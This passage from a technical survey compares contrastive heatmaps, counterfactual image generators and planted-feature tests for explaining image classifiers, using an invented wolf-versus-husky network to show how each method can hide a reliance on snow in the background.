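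Wang and Vasconcelos added the third map because the first two are too coarse for similar classes. An ordinary heatmap tends to cover most of a bird, so the maps for two related species overlap almost everywhere. The wolf picture shows the problem on a small scale. With the Grad-CAM maps from the previous section as the first two factors, the product is

$$\begin{bmatrix}3 & 4\\ 2 & 2\end{bmatrix}\cdot\begin{bmatrix}1.5 & 0\\ 4.5 & 4.5\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}4.5 & 0\\ 9 & 9\end{bmatrix}$$

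The snow is strongest, but the fur at the top left keeps half its strength even though it counts equally for both classes. Multiplication doesn't cancel shared evidence as subtraction does, so the confidence map has to suppress what remains.

They tested their maps on photographs of 200 bird species with 15 labelled body parts, and treated the parts that differ most between two species as the right answer. On VGG16, the maps reached a precision of 0.84 when the contrast species was chosen at random and 0.64 when it was a smaller network's guess, which is usually a more similar species. An earlier method that searched through all combinations of features scored 0.76 and 0.56 respectively, and took over 1,000 times as long.

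This kind of test is poorly suited to finding spurious features because it assumes the classifier tells the species apart by their bodies. If a network separated two albatross species by the sea behind them, a faithful map would highlight the sea and get a low score. Wang and Vasconcelos list highlighted background among the faults of the earlier method, but the network may have used the background.

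SCOUT also produces the reverse map, on a photograph of the contrast class, so a viewer sees the white throat and yellow bill of a Laysan albatross next to the black throat and bill of a sooty albatross. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) likewise pairs two maps to explain why a network mislabelled a cactus wren as "Geococcyx", the roadrunner genus. One map highlights the head, which supported the wrong answer, and the other highlights the area around the feet, which would have supported the right one.

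A model's output often contains several competing classes, which may refer to different objects. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) begins with a case that needs only one comparison. GoogLeNet gave a photograph of a screwdriver a 49% probability for "screwdriver" and 38% for "syringe", and the Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical. After subtraction, the "screwdriver" map highlighted the handle and the "syringe" map highlighted the shaft.

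Another photograph shows a cello and a guitar, and the network's top five classes are cello, acoustic guitar, banjo, violin and electric guitar. Here it makes little sense to contrast "cello" with all the others at once, since only "violin" competes for the same object. The method of Xie and colleagues, CWOX, therefore sorts classes into groups beforehand. It runs the classifier on the training images, lists the top classes for each one, and groups classes that often appear on the same list. The explanation then has two stages:

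1. Subtract the map for the other groups from the map for one group. In the example this separates the right side of the picture, with the cello, from the left.
2. Within each group, subtract the map for the rival classes from the map for one class, and keep only the regions that survived the first stage. The bottom of the instrument's body speaks for "cello", and the middle of the strings for "violin".

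### How much to subtract

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strength of the contrast adjustable. It applies Grad-CAM to $f_c - \gamma f_d$, the logit of the target class $c$ minus $\gamma$ times the logit of a similar class $d$. If $\gamma$ is 0, the result is ordinary Grad-CAM. Larger values concentrate the map on features that distinguish the two classes. For a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM highlights the blue body, which is also evidence for the similar grandala, while Finer-CAM highlights the wings, where the two birds differ in colour.

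Their default is 0.6, so shared evidence shrinks without disappearing. In the wolf picture, the weights for fur, muzzle and snow become 1.2, 0.1 and 2. The snow is now the hottest region, but the animal is still clearly visible.

The order of the steps matters because ordinary Grad-CAM hides evidence against a class. If snow had a weight of −1 for "husky", subtracting the finished maps would give the snow cells a value of 2. Subtracting the weights first, as Finer-CAM does, would give them a value of 3. Zhang and colleagues also found that subtracting finished maps produced noisier heatmaps.

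CASE has no strength setting. It removes the part of the target gradient that points in the same direction as the contrast gradient. With $g_u$ for the target gradient and $\bar g$ for the contrast gradient, which is usually an average over several classes, the remainder is

$$g_u^{\perp} = g_u - \frac{\langle g_u,\bar g\rangle}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

For the wolf picture, the dot product of the two weight lists is $3\cdot3 + 1\cdot1.5 + 2\cdot0 = 10.5$, and the squared length of the "husky" list is $3^2+1.5^2+0^2 = 11.25$. CASE therefore subtracts 10.5/11.25, or about 0.93, times the "husky" weights. This leaves 0.2 for fur, −0.4 for muzzle and 2 for snow.

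| Method | Top left (fur) | Top right (head) | Each snow cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for "wolf" | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Difference of logits | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |
| SCOUT without its confidence map | 4.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Finer-CAM with γ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| CASE | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2 |

All four contrastive versions rank the snow highest, but they differ in how much of the animal they leave in the picture, which may affect what a viewer concludes.

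The formula also explains much of CASE's success on the overlap test. Removing the "husky" direction from the "wolf" gradient, and the "wolf" direction from the "husky" gradient, leaves two remainders that point away from each other. The cosine of the angle between them is minus the cosine of the original angle, so the more alike the two gradients were, the more opposed the remainders are. In the example, the cosine changes from 0.84 to −0.84, and the hottest region is the snow for "wolf" and the head for "husky". The method produces low overlap whenever the network's top two classes serve as each other's contrast, so low overlap is no evidence that the highlighted regions are the right ones.

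### The contrast class can hide the fault

So far the contrast class has been "husky", which the network doesn't associate with snow. Now add a third class, "arctic fox", with weights of 2 for fur, 0 for muzzle and 2 for snow. The difference from "wolf" is 1, 1 and 0, and the map becomes

$$L_{\text{wolf}-\text{fox}} = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

This map no longer highlights the snow, just as in the earlier polar bear example. A developer who saw only this map would conclude that the network recognises wolves by their heads.

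The same thing happens with real backgrounds. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlights the beach around a bird, and they suggest that the beach may bias the prediction. Finer-CAM removes this highlighting when the contrast species appear in similar surroundings. They count this as an advantage because they want to find the features that distinguish one species from another, but it also removes evidence that would help someone check whether the network relies on beaches.

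The usual rules for picking a contrast class make this more likely. Xie and colleagues list five from earlier work: all other classes together, any other class, the class with the second-highest probability, a class the user picks, and the class a smaller model predicts. In the invented network, "arctic fox" scores 2 and "husky" 1.875, so contrasting with the second-highest class hides the snow.

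CASE takes its contrast classes from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class on held-out pictures. If these pictures share the bias of the training data, with every wolf in snow and no husky in snow, the snow separates the two classes almost perfectly. The classifier will rarely confuse them, so CASE is unlikely to use "husky" as a contrast class for "wolf". It is more likely to use other animals that live in snow. A smaller model trained on the same pictures may well have the same problem.

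Grouping can also hide the feature that separated two classes. Suppose CWOX puts "wolf" and "husky" in one group and "arctic fox" in another. Snow supports the fox more strongly than it supports the wolf–husky pair, so the first stage drops both snow cells. The second stage looks only at the remaining cells, where the fur cancels out and the muzzle favours "husky". The map for "wolf rather than husky" is therefore empty, even though the snow determined which of the two scored higher.

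A feature that supports both classes equally always cancels, so a search for spurious features needs several contrast classes, preferably ones photographed in different surroundings. The maps should also stay separate. Zhang and colleagues show that each contrast can bring out a different part. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlights the yellow neck and chest, and contrasts with three similar birds highlight the wing, the head and the back. By default, however, Finer-CAM averages the contrasts with three similar classes. Averaging the full husky and fox contrasts in the wolf picture gives

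$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 0.75\\ 1 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

in which the snow has lost half its strength and barely stands out from the head. Each further class that shares the snow would weaken it more.

A contrast also helps less when the classes are less similar. Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than its closest rival's. The difference was 0.174 for Grad-CAM, 0.198 for a contrast with the network's second choice, 0.178 for the third and 0.174 for the fourth, so contrasting with the fourth choice gave no gain over Grad-CAM. They also report that Finer-CAM often fails to improve on Grad-CAM for images the classifier gets wrong, which are the ones a developer most wants to understand.

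### Contrast with a group of pictures

The contrast can also be a set of pictures, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose in *DiffCAM*. They illustrate the idea with a student who fails a language test. Writing affects the result more than reading does, so a method based on the model's sensitivity attributes the failure to the writing score. But this student writes as well as those who passed and reads much worse, so reading better explains the difference.

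For images, DiffCAM averages each feature map over the picture, which gives a list of feature values $z$. It does the same for every picture in the reference group and computes their mean $\hat\mu$ and a matrix $S$ that records how much the features vary within the group. The weights for the heatmap are then

$$w = S^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)$$

A feature gets a large weight if the picture differs from the reference group on that feature and the group itself varies little on it. The reference pictures can belong to any class or have no labels at all. When Li and colleagues compared misread handwritten zeros with other zeros, the maps highlighted broken loops and stray strokes, which the researchers consider the likely causes of the errors.

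With the husky in snow as the target and huskies on grass as the reference group, snow is the main difference, and DiffCAM's map highlights it. But the class weights $w_{kj}$ don't appear in the formula, so the map would highlight the snow just as strongly if the classifier gave it a weight of zero for every class. The map shows how an image differs from the reference group in the features that the network computes. This can point to what Neuhaus and colleagues call a correlated feature, but the developer still has to find out whether the classifier uses it.

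### Judging a map by its question

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify heatmaps by the question each is used to answer. The question can be *pointwise* ("why husky?") or *contrastive* ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and it can concern a single class or a broader group ("why dog?"). They point out that a map of fur texture may be a good explanation of why a dog is a husky rather than a shih-tzu, but irrelevant to why it is a dog rather than a cat.

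The invented network gives a different map for each kind of question. For a question about a group, the table uses the average of the members' weights.

| Question | Top left (fur) | Top right (head) | Each snow cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why wolf? | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Why wolf rather than husky? | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Why wolf rather than arctic fox? | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Why wolf or husky, rather than arctic fox? | 1 | 2.25 | −1 |

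The same snow counts for the answer in the first two rows, makes no difference in the third, and counts against the answer in the fourth. None of these maps is wrong, but if a heatmap is published without its question, readers can't tell which of these roles the snow played.

A common test of heatmaps removes the highlighted regions and measures how far the predicted class's score falls. In the wolf picture, covering the head lowers the "wolf" score more than covering one snow cell does, so a map that highlights the head scores better. If the test measures the lead over "husky" instead, a map that highlights the snow scores better, because only covering the snow reduces that lead. This may be why CASE did no better than its rivals when Williamson and colleagues measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. On VGG, covering CASE's top pixels lowered the probability by 0.132 on average,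 compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM.

Researchers disagree about how to test contrastive maps. Xie and colleagues delete the hottest pixels and track the probability of the target class multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals. By this measure, CWOX clearly beat separate Grad-CAM maps and a two-map version of SCOUT. Elisha and colleagues object that multiplying the probabilities penalises a map when the rival class had a low probability to begin with, and that the test relies on a threshold suited to maps with many zero values. Instead, they black out between 10% and 90% of the pixels and track the difference between the two probabilities.

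Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed, did best on their tests. It came third on one of the tests proposed by Xie and colleagues, which the researchers take as a sign that the older test is flawed. They may be right, but a weakness in the method could also explain the ranking. They also find that methods score much higher when the contrast is a single class than when it is a whole group (22.6 against 4.5 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50), and infer that the single contrast may be easier to explain. However, they calculate the two scores with different formulas, which may explain part of the gap.

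## What does a counterfactual image add, and when does it mislead?

Heatmaps, contrastive or not, are overlays on an unchanged picture. A counterfactual image is an edited version of the picture, which the classifier then scores again. In the invented network, bare ground has no weight for either class. Replacing the snow in the husky picture with bare ground lowers the "wolf" score from 2.75 to 1.75, below the "husky" score of 1.875, so the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky". The edit tests how the snow affects the answer, which a heatmap does not do.

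Almost any answer a vision model gives will change under some edit to the image, possibly one that nobody can see or one that replaces the whole photograph. Methods for making counterfactual images differ mainly in how they narrow down the choice of edit.

### Which change counts as the smallest?

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe the usual approach as an optimisation problem. For a picture $x$ and a target class $t$, it amounts to

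$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_t(x') > f_k(x')\ \text{for every other class } k, \quad x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two pictures, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. The new picture must reach the target class, look real and stay as close to the original as possible.

A counterfactual image depends on how the method measures distance from the original. In the invented network, the lead of "wolf" over "husky" is $(2s - 0.5m)/4$, where $s$ is the total amount of snow in the four cells and $m$ the total amount of muzzle. The photograph has $s=2$ and $m=1$. If only the snow changes, the prediction becomes "husky" once $s$ falls below 0.25, so almost an eighth of the snow can stay. If the method instead minimises the sum of squared changes, it alters both features. When the two classes tie, the snow has fallen to 0.35 and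 the muzzle has grown to 1.41. This second image is closer to the original by that measure but harder to interpret, because it shows both less snow and a longer muzzle even though the snow accounts for 94% of the shift in the lead.

*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) lists six criteria for a good counterfactual and treats closeness and the number of changed features as separate goals.

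| Criterion | Requirement | In the wolf picture |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the target class | "Husky" scores highest |
| Realism | The result looks like a real photograph | The dog stands on believable ground |
| Proximity | The result stays close to the original | Same dog, same pose |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Only the snow changes |
| Diversity | Several counterfactuals for one picture differ from each other | One changes the ground, another the muzzle |
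| Faithfulness | The change matches what the classifier has learned | The ground changes because the classifier uses it |

Bender and colleagues think researchers have paid too much attention to realism and proximity to the original image. They value a crude image that correctly exposes a classifier's reliance on the background over a realistic one that does not. They also prefer one decisive change to several faint, unrelated ones, even if the faint changes stay closer to the original.

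### Removing parts until the answer changes

The simplest methods only remove parts of the image. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) adapts one of them, SEDC, from text classification. SEDC divides an image into segments and covers them one at a time. If no single segment changes the predicted class, SEDC starts with the one that lowered that class's score most, tries covering each of the others along with it, and keeps adding segments until the class changes. In a photograph of a chihuahua divided into 37 segments, covering two near the nose changed the prediction to "French bulldog".

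In the wolf picture, SEDC would start with the head, because covering it lowers the "wolf" score most. It would next try sets that include the head, but covering these never puts "husky" ahead of "wolf", because the head is even stronger evidence for "husky". A second version, SEDC-T, looks for a change to a named class and ranks segments by the gap between the two scores. Covering one snow cell reduces that gap from 0.875 to 0.375, more than covering any other cell does, and covering the second snow cell as well changes the answer to "husky".

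Vermeire and Martens compared SEDC with LIME and with SHAP, which estimates each segment's average contribution over many combinations of segments. For 100 photographs of cats, they covered the segments that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, using as many as SEDC had needed to change the predicted class. This changed the class in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP, compared with 100% for SEDC by construction. The segments ranked most important are therefore often not the ones that determine the predicted class.

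They also ran SEDC-T on 2,121 misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the target, and it found a solution within 15 seconds for 86% of them. The network had labelled one picture of a beacon "missile", and the decisive segment contained clouds that looked like an exhaust plume. Many of the failures were photographs of a desk or computer with a small mouse on it, where the correct label was "mouse" but the network's answer was also defensible.

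As with occlusion, the result depends on what covers a segment. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves large shapes, while a flat colour removes both but can still look like snow.

#### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, remove concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of segments. They use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as vectors in a shared space, so they can get a direction for "forest" from a few captions that mention forests. For other classifiers, they use a linear map to translate between the classifier's internal features and CLIP's. To erase a concept, the method alters the features until the concept's strength is zero, then runs the last part of the classifier on the altered features.

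They define a *contrastive* set as a smallest group of concepts whose erasure changes the answer, and an *abductive* set as a smallest group that preserves the answer when everything else is erased. In the invented network, "snow" alone is both kinds of set, because erasing it changes the answer from "wolf" to "husky", and erasing everything else leaves the answer as "wolf".

An abductive set that contains only background is therefore evidence of a harmful spurious feature, one that triggers the class by itself. Canizales and colleagues report that "harbour" alone was enough for the answer "ship" on some photographs, and "forest" alone was enough for "deer". However, the erasure happens inside the network, not in the picture. Captions about harbours usually accompany photographs with ships, so the direction for "harbour" may also partly represent ships.

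A single image can have many contrastive sets. One search on a ResNet-18 network found an average of 1,602 per correctly classified photograph of a car, most of which applied to few other images. For each of the four groups of images that Canizales and colleagues discuss in detail, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer sets that together covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger sets.

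They asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which concepts were relevant to each class, and found many sets that mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. Some of the concepts are hard to interpret. When CLIP itself classified satellite photographs, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely shared explanations for "annual crop". The direction labelled "fairy" probably responds to something else in these images. The searches also rely on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original answer. Restoring a concept that supports a rival class could do so, although they report evidence that the assumption usually holds.

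### Swapping in parts of another picture

A counterfactual image can show what would have to appear in a picture for the network to change its answer, which removing parts of the picture can't. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes this material from a second photograph that the network assigns to the target class. The method tries copying each cell of the second photograph's feature maps into each cell of the first's, keeps the swap that most raises the target class's probability, and repeats this until the answer changes. On a 7-by-7 grid, the first step requires 2,401 trials. The viewer sees both photographs with the swapped regions marked, such as the beaks of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant.

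The swap that changes the classifier's output most can produce an absurd image. Suppose the second photograph shows a similar husky on grass, and grass has no weight for either class. Copying a patch of grass over one snow cell reduces the lead of "wolf" to 0.375. Copying the other dog's head there reduces it to 0.25, because this removes snow and adds evidence for "husky". The search would therefore choose the head, and the resulting image would show a second head on the ground.

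Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, found the same problem in real networks, where the older method might replace a wing with a head. They added a second network, trained without labels, that measures whether two cells show the same kind of thing, and they let the search draw on several photographs of the target class. On a dataset of 200 bird species, with a VGG-16 classifier, they measured each addition separately:

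| Method | Swaps between matching body parts | Swaps needed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With matching and several photographs | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| The same, after discarding unlikely pairs | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Matching alone increases the number of swaps an explanation needs, because it rules out some of the most effective ones. The full method needs fewer swaps because it has more photographs to choose from. Even so, it matched body parts in only about a third of its swaps.

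Like the bird test for SCOUT, these measures would give a method a lower score for correctly showing that a model relies on the background. Matching could also make this reliance harder to find if the second network represents sea and beach as different kinds of thing, because the method would then be less likely to make the swap that reveals it.

### Generating a new picture

Generative methods show the changed picture itself. Goyal and colleagues rejected the obvious way to make one, which is to adjust all the pixels in whatever direction raises the target class's score, because the result is unlikely to mean anything to a person. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a tiny change to each number shifts the gap between two logits by 0.00001, all the changes together shift it by 1.5, which is more than the lead of "wolf" in the invented network. The network's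 answer flips, but a person still sees the same husky in the same snow. Researchers call such an image an *adversarial example*.

Requiring a counterfactual to stay close to the original photograph makes invisible noise more likely, because such noise barely changes the photograph. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained a network to draw counterfactuals and penalised differences from the original, the network began to add imperceptible noise instead of changing the object. They replaced the penalty with one that compares the counterfactual's distance from the original with its distance from real pictures of the target class.

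One defence uses a *robust* classifier, trained on adversarial examples so that it no longer reacts to such noise. Its score for a class rises only when the pixels change visibly. But the classifier that needs explaining, the target classifier, is usually a different one. DVCE (2022) follows the target classifier's gradient when it roughly agrees with the robust classifier's gradient, and otherwise shifts it toward the robust one. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) objects that the robust classifier can then hide what the target classifier has learned. If the two gradients differ greatly, the image mainly explains the robust classifier.

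The other defence is to search only among pictures that a generative model can produce. An invertible network, for instance, turns every picture into a code and every code back into a picture, so a method can adjust the code instead of the pixels. A diffusion model removes noise from images step by step, and passing the classifier's gradient back through those steps filters out much of the part that would lead to unrealistic pictures.

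#### DiG-IN, step by step

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, to make counterfactuals for any image classifier that provides gradients. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A captioning program describes the photograph, including its background, for example "an image of a dog at the beach".
2. An inversion method finds the random noise and the settings from which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph almost exactly.
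3. Stable Diffusion's internal attention maps show which places in the picture respond to the word "dog". The method picks five points there, and a segmentation program expands them into an outline of the animal.
4. The method replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption and reuses the attention maps, so that the layout stays similar.
5. Over 20 rounds, it adjusts the noise and the text settings to increase

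$$\log p_t(x') - w_1\lVert(1-S)\odot(z'-z)\rVert^2 - w_2\lVert(1-S)\odot(x'-x)\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards the classifier's confidence in the target class. The other two penalise changes to the background, one in the pixels $x$ and the other in $z$, the compressed code that Stable Diffusion works in. The mask $S$ is about 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the object can change freely. In each round, the method averages the classifier's response over 16 random crops with added noise, because a change that still affects the classifier under these conditions is less likely to be adversarial.

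After the name swap alone, the picture of a Walker hound turned into a "redbone" had a confidence of 0.00. The fifth step, the optimisation, raised it to 0.99. Each round of optimisation runs through 20 denoising steps, so one counterfactual takes about 400, in addition to the inversion.

Augustin and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to rate pictures from DiG-IN and DVCE without telling them which method had made each picture. The researchers drew the 30 examples at random from cases where both methods reached a confidence of 0.8.

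| Statement about the counterfactual | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| It is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| It shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| It changes mainly the class object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| It is the better of the two | 18.1% | 59.5% |

These ratings show that people prefer DiG-IN's pictures, but nobody tested whether the pictures helped them understand the classifier. Under the third statement, an unchanged background counts as a strength, but it isn't one if the classifier depends on the background.

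Most of this research uses small networks, but the method also works on more recent models. CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's viaducts "steel arch bridge". When Augustin and colleagues generated versions of these pictures that CLIP classified as viaducts, the arches changed shape, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by the shape of the arch instead of the material. They also examined the mistakes of EVA02-L, which reaches 90.05% accuracy on ImageNet, and found that most came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

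### What a fixed background hides

In the wolf photograph, all the snow lies outside the outline of the dog. If the background can't change, the only way to make "husky" win is to increase the muzzle feature from 1 to more than 8. The search would either fail or produce a dog with a greatly exaggerated muzzle, standing in the same snow. From that image, a viewer would conclude that the classifier tells wolves from huskies by their muzzles. DiG-IN penalises changes to the background without forbidding them, so some of the snow might disappear, but the penalty still favours the misleading image.

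Augustin and colleagues avoid this with a second procedure that reverses the mask, holding the object fixed and letting the background change. It raises or lowers one of the classifier's internal features instead of a class score. Earlier researchers had marked one such feature as spurious for "fiddler crab". Raising it produced more sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" rose and fell sharply. Dry grass had the same effect on "prairie chicken".

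They take this as a strong sign of harmful spurious features. Strictly, it shows only that the background matters while the animal is present. Another of their tests comes closer to the definition. They started with pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and increased a component of the "great white shark" score that Neuhaus and colleagues had linked to water. The water's surface changed and no part of a shark appeared, but the classifier labeled the pictures "great white shark" even though the boat and the alligator were still visible.

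A method that uses a heatmap to choose where to edit can also keep the wrong region unchanged. Luu and colleagues allow edits only in regions where the heatmap is above a threshold. They do this to prevent needless edits, which could make viewers believe that the classifier relies on the edited features. In the wolf picture, Grad-CAM's values divided by their maximum are 0.75 and 1 for the animal and 0.5 for each snow cell. With a threshold of 0.6, the snow could not be edited, and the counterfactual would have the same bias toward the animal as the heatmap.

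*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and deliberately protects spurious features from edits. Its method, CECAS, trains a network to split the classifier's internal features into a part that determines the label and a part that merely accompanies it, then penalises any edit that changes the second part. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on such features, but argue that changing them rarely gives a useful explanation. For example, they consider changing a traffic sign's shape to turn "stop" into "go" less informative than changing its text.

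That argument makes sense for someone who wants to know which real-world change should alter the answer. But a developer looking for faults may need the explanation to reveal the sign's shape. If CECAS correctly identified snow as spurious, it would leave the snow unchanged, and the resulting image would make a wolf classifier that relies on snow look sound.

### Changes that the classifier did not need

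A generator can also add things that have little to do with the classifier. Suppose the target class is "hummingbird" and a bird feeder appears in the new picture. The feeder may be there because it raises the classifier's score for "hummingbird", or because feeders and hummingbirds often appear together in Stable Diffusion's training pictures. The counterfactual looks the same in both cases. To find out, one has to remove the feeder, leave the bird as it is, and run the classifier again.

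DiG-IN's results show both influences. With the same photograph and target class, four classifiers led to clearly different pictures, so the classifier does affect the result. But the name swap sometimes changes the picture far more than necessary, and 20 rounds of optimisation don't always undo this. One polar bear became a valid brown bear with the original layout, but the "American black bear" version differed too much from the original to be useful. Stable Diffusion did not associate "Clumber" with a breed of spaniel and generated a person.

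Even a clean edit usually changes several properties at once. Replacing snow with grass makes the lower half of the picture darker, greener and rougher. This would change the prediction of a classifier that responds to any bright ground as well as one that recognises snow, so the counterfactual, like the heatmap, can't distinguish between them. Replacing the snow with pale sand could, because only the bright-ground classifier would still predict "wolf".

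The strength of an edit can also cause confusion. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the boundary between two classes as a mirror in the classifier's feature space. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves the picture's features in a straight line across the boundary until the probabilities of the two classes have swapped. A trained generator draws each step, so the viewer sees a gradual transition instead of a single result. In the invented network, this line ends at a snow value of −1.29, which is below the value for no snow. No photograph has such features, and whatever the generator drew there would come from its own training.

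### One picture shows one route

A classifier may have several ways to reach an answer, and a single counterfactual shows only one of them. Bender and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises blond people. Darkening the hair changes its answer, but so does adding a beard or other male features, which shows that the network also uses gender. Someone who saw only the counterfactual with darker hair would think the network worked as intended.

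Running a counterfactual method again with a different random seed often produces nearly the same picture. Bender and colleagues therefore designed SCE to avoid repeating changes it has already made. If the first counterfactual removes a person's bow tie, the second has to change something else, such as the hat or the background. To keep each picture simple, SCE also restores the original pixels after every step wherever a change wasn't needed.

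SCE's third addition addresses adversarial examples, which Bender and colleagues point out also exist among realistic images. A classifier's score can have small dips and bumps that don't reflect its overall behaviour, and a search for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer tends to end in one of them. SCE therefore trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient, but uses the original classifier to check whether the answer has changed.

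In one test, they added a copyright-like tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling, then trained a ResNet-18 to recognise smiles. They compared SCE with three other diffusion-based methods. To check whether a counterfactual that flipped the classifier's prediction was adversarial, they trained another copy of the classifier and counted how often its prediction flipped too. The diversity score is 0 if two counterfactuals for the same photograph change the same properties.

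| Method | Photographs flipped | Flips shared by the copy | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 72.5 | 30.9 |

DiME flipped the classifier's answer for most photographs, but very few of those edits also flipped the copy's answer. The comparison somewhat favours SCE because its search uses a similar copy, though the two copies started from different random weights. With a vision transformer as the classifier, SCE still led on both measures, but only 63.9% of its successful edits also flipped the copy's answer, and its diversity score fell to 22.7.

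In a simpler test that bears more directly on spurious features, Bender and colleagues generated pictures of a small square on a plain background and asked a network to judge the square's brightness. The background's brightness correlated with the square's in the training pictures, and the network learned to use the background. They measured how often the counterfactuals changed the background, relative to how often the background dominated the network's answer. SCE scored 104%, ACE 37%, FastDiME 7% and DiME 0%. Most of the counterfactuals from the three older methods thus missed the feature the network depended on. ACE changed the network's answer on only 3.4% of the pictures, so its score rests on few cases.

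Without the smooth copy, SCE changed the model's answer on only 2% of the same pictures, instead of all of them. Removing the step that keeps edits sparse lowered the diversity score from 95.5 to 6.5, because each counterfactual changed so much that the next one had little left to vary. The smooth gradients also let SCE change the answer in fewer steps than ACE, and it stops as soon as the answer changes, but training the copy takes time beforehand.

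Smoothing can also hide faults. A dip in the score that the smoothed copy doesn't reproduce is still part of the classifier in use, which will misclassify any ordinary photographs that fall into it. SCE is designed to ignore such quirks and show the classifier's broad tendencies.

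## Do heatmaps point to a spurious feature that was planted?

Bender and colleagues could tell that most counterfactuals had missed the misleading background because they had put it into the training pictures themselves. Researchers test heatmaps the same way. They plant a feature in the pictures of one class, train a network, confirm that it relies on the feature, and check whether the heatmap highlights it.

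### Planting a tag and confirming that the model uses it

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a spurious feature to someone who doesn't know about it. They trained networks to sort X-rays of hands into five age groups, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands.

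A network trained on these pictures might still not rely on the tag. The researchers tested this by adding the feature to clean pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, then measuring the share it now assigned to the planted class. If 180 of 200 hand X-rays become "pre-puberty" once a tag is added, the score is 0.90. They called a network *spurious* if its score was above 0.85, and *normal* if it stayed below 0.10 for every class and all three features. A tag that produces a score above 0.85 is a harmful spurious feature, because it triggers the class in pictures of something else. The researchers excluded networks between the thresholds, so the results don't cover a model that relies on a tag only some of the time.

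With both kinds of network available, they could make four comparisons:

| Measure | Heatmap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the true feature | Spurious model, tagged picture | An ideal map that marks only the tag |
| Clean-image similarity | Spurious model, clean picture | The normal model's heatmap of a clean picture |
| False alarm between models | Normal model, tagged picture | The spurious model's heatmap of a tagged picture |
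| False alarm against the true feature | Normal model, tagged picture | An ideal map that marks only the tag |

A good method would score high on the first measure and low on the other three. All four use SSIM, the image-similarity metric that Binder and colleagues criticised in the randomisation test. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

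### The tag results

Across the three sets of pictures, the heatmaps' match scores with the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88. The researchers concluded that heatmaps can reveal a visible feature when the user knows what to look for. But the normal models' heatmaps matched the tag almost as well, scoring 0.41 to 0.81. In this table, "gradient methods" means the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

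| Pictures | Method | Match, spurious model | Match, normal model | Clean-image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient methods | 0.65–0.67 | 0.46–0.56 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knees | Gradient methods | 0.47–0.51 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Gradient methods | 0.71–0.79 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.39–0.42 |
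| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

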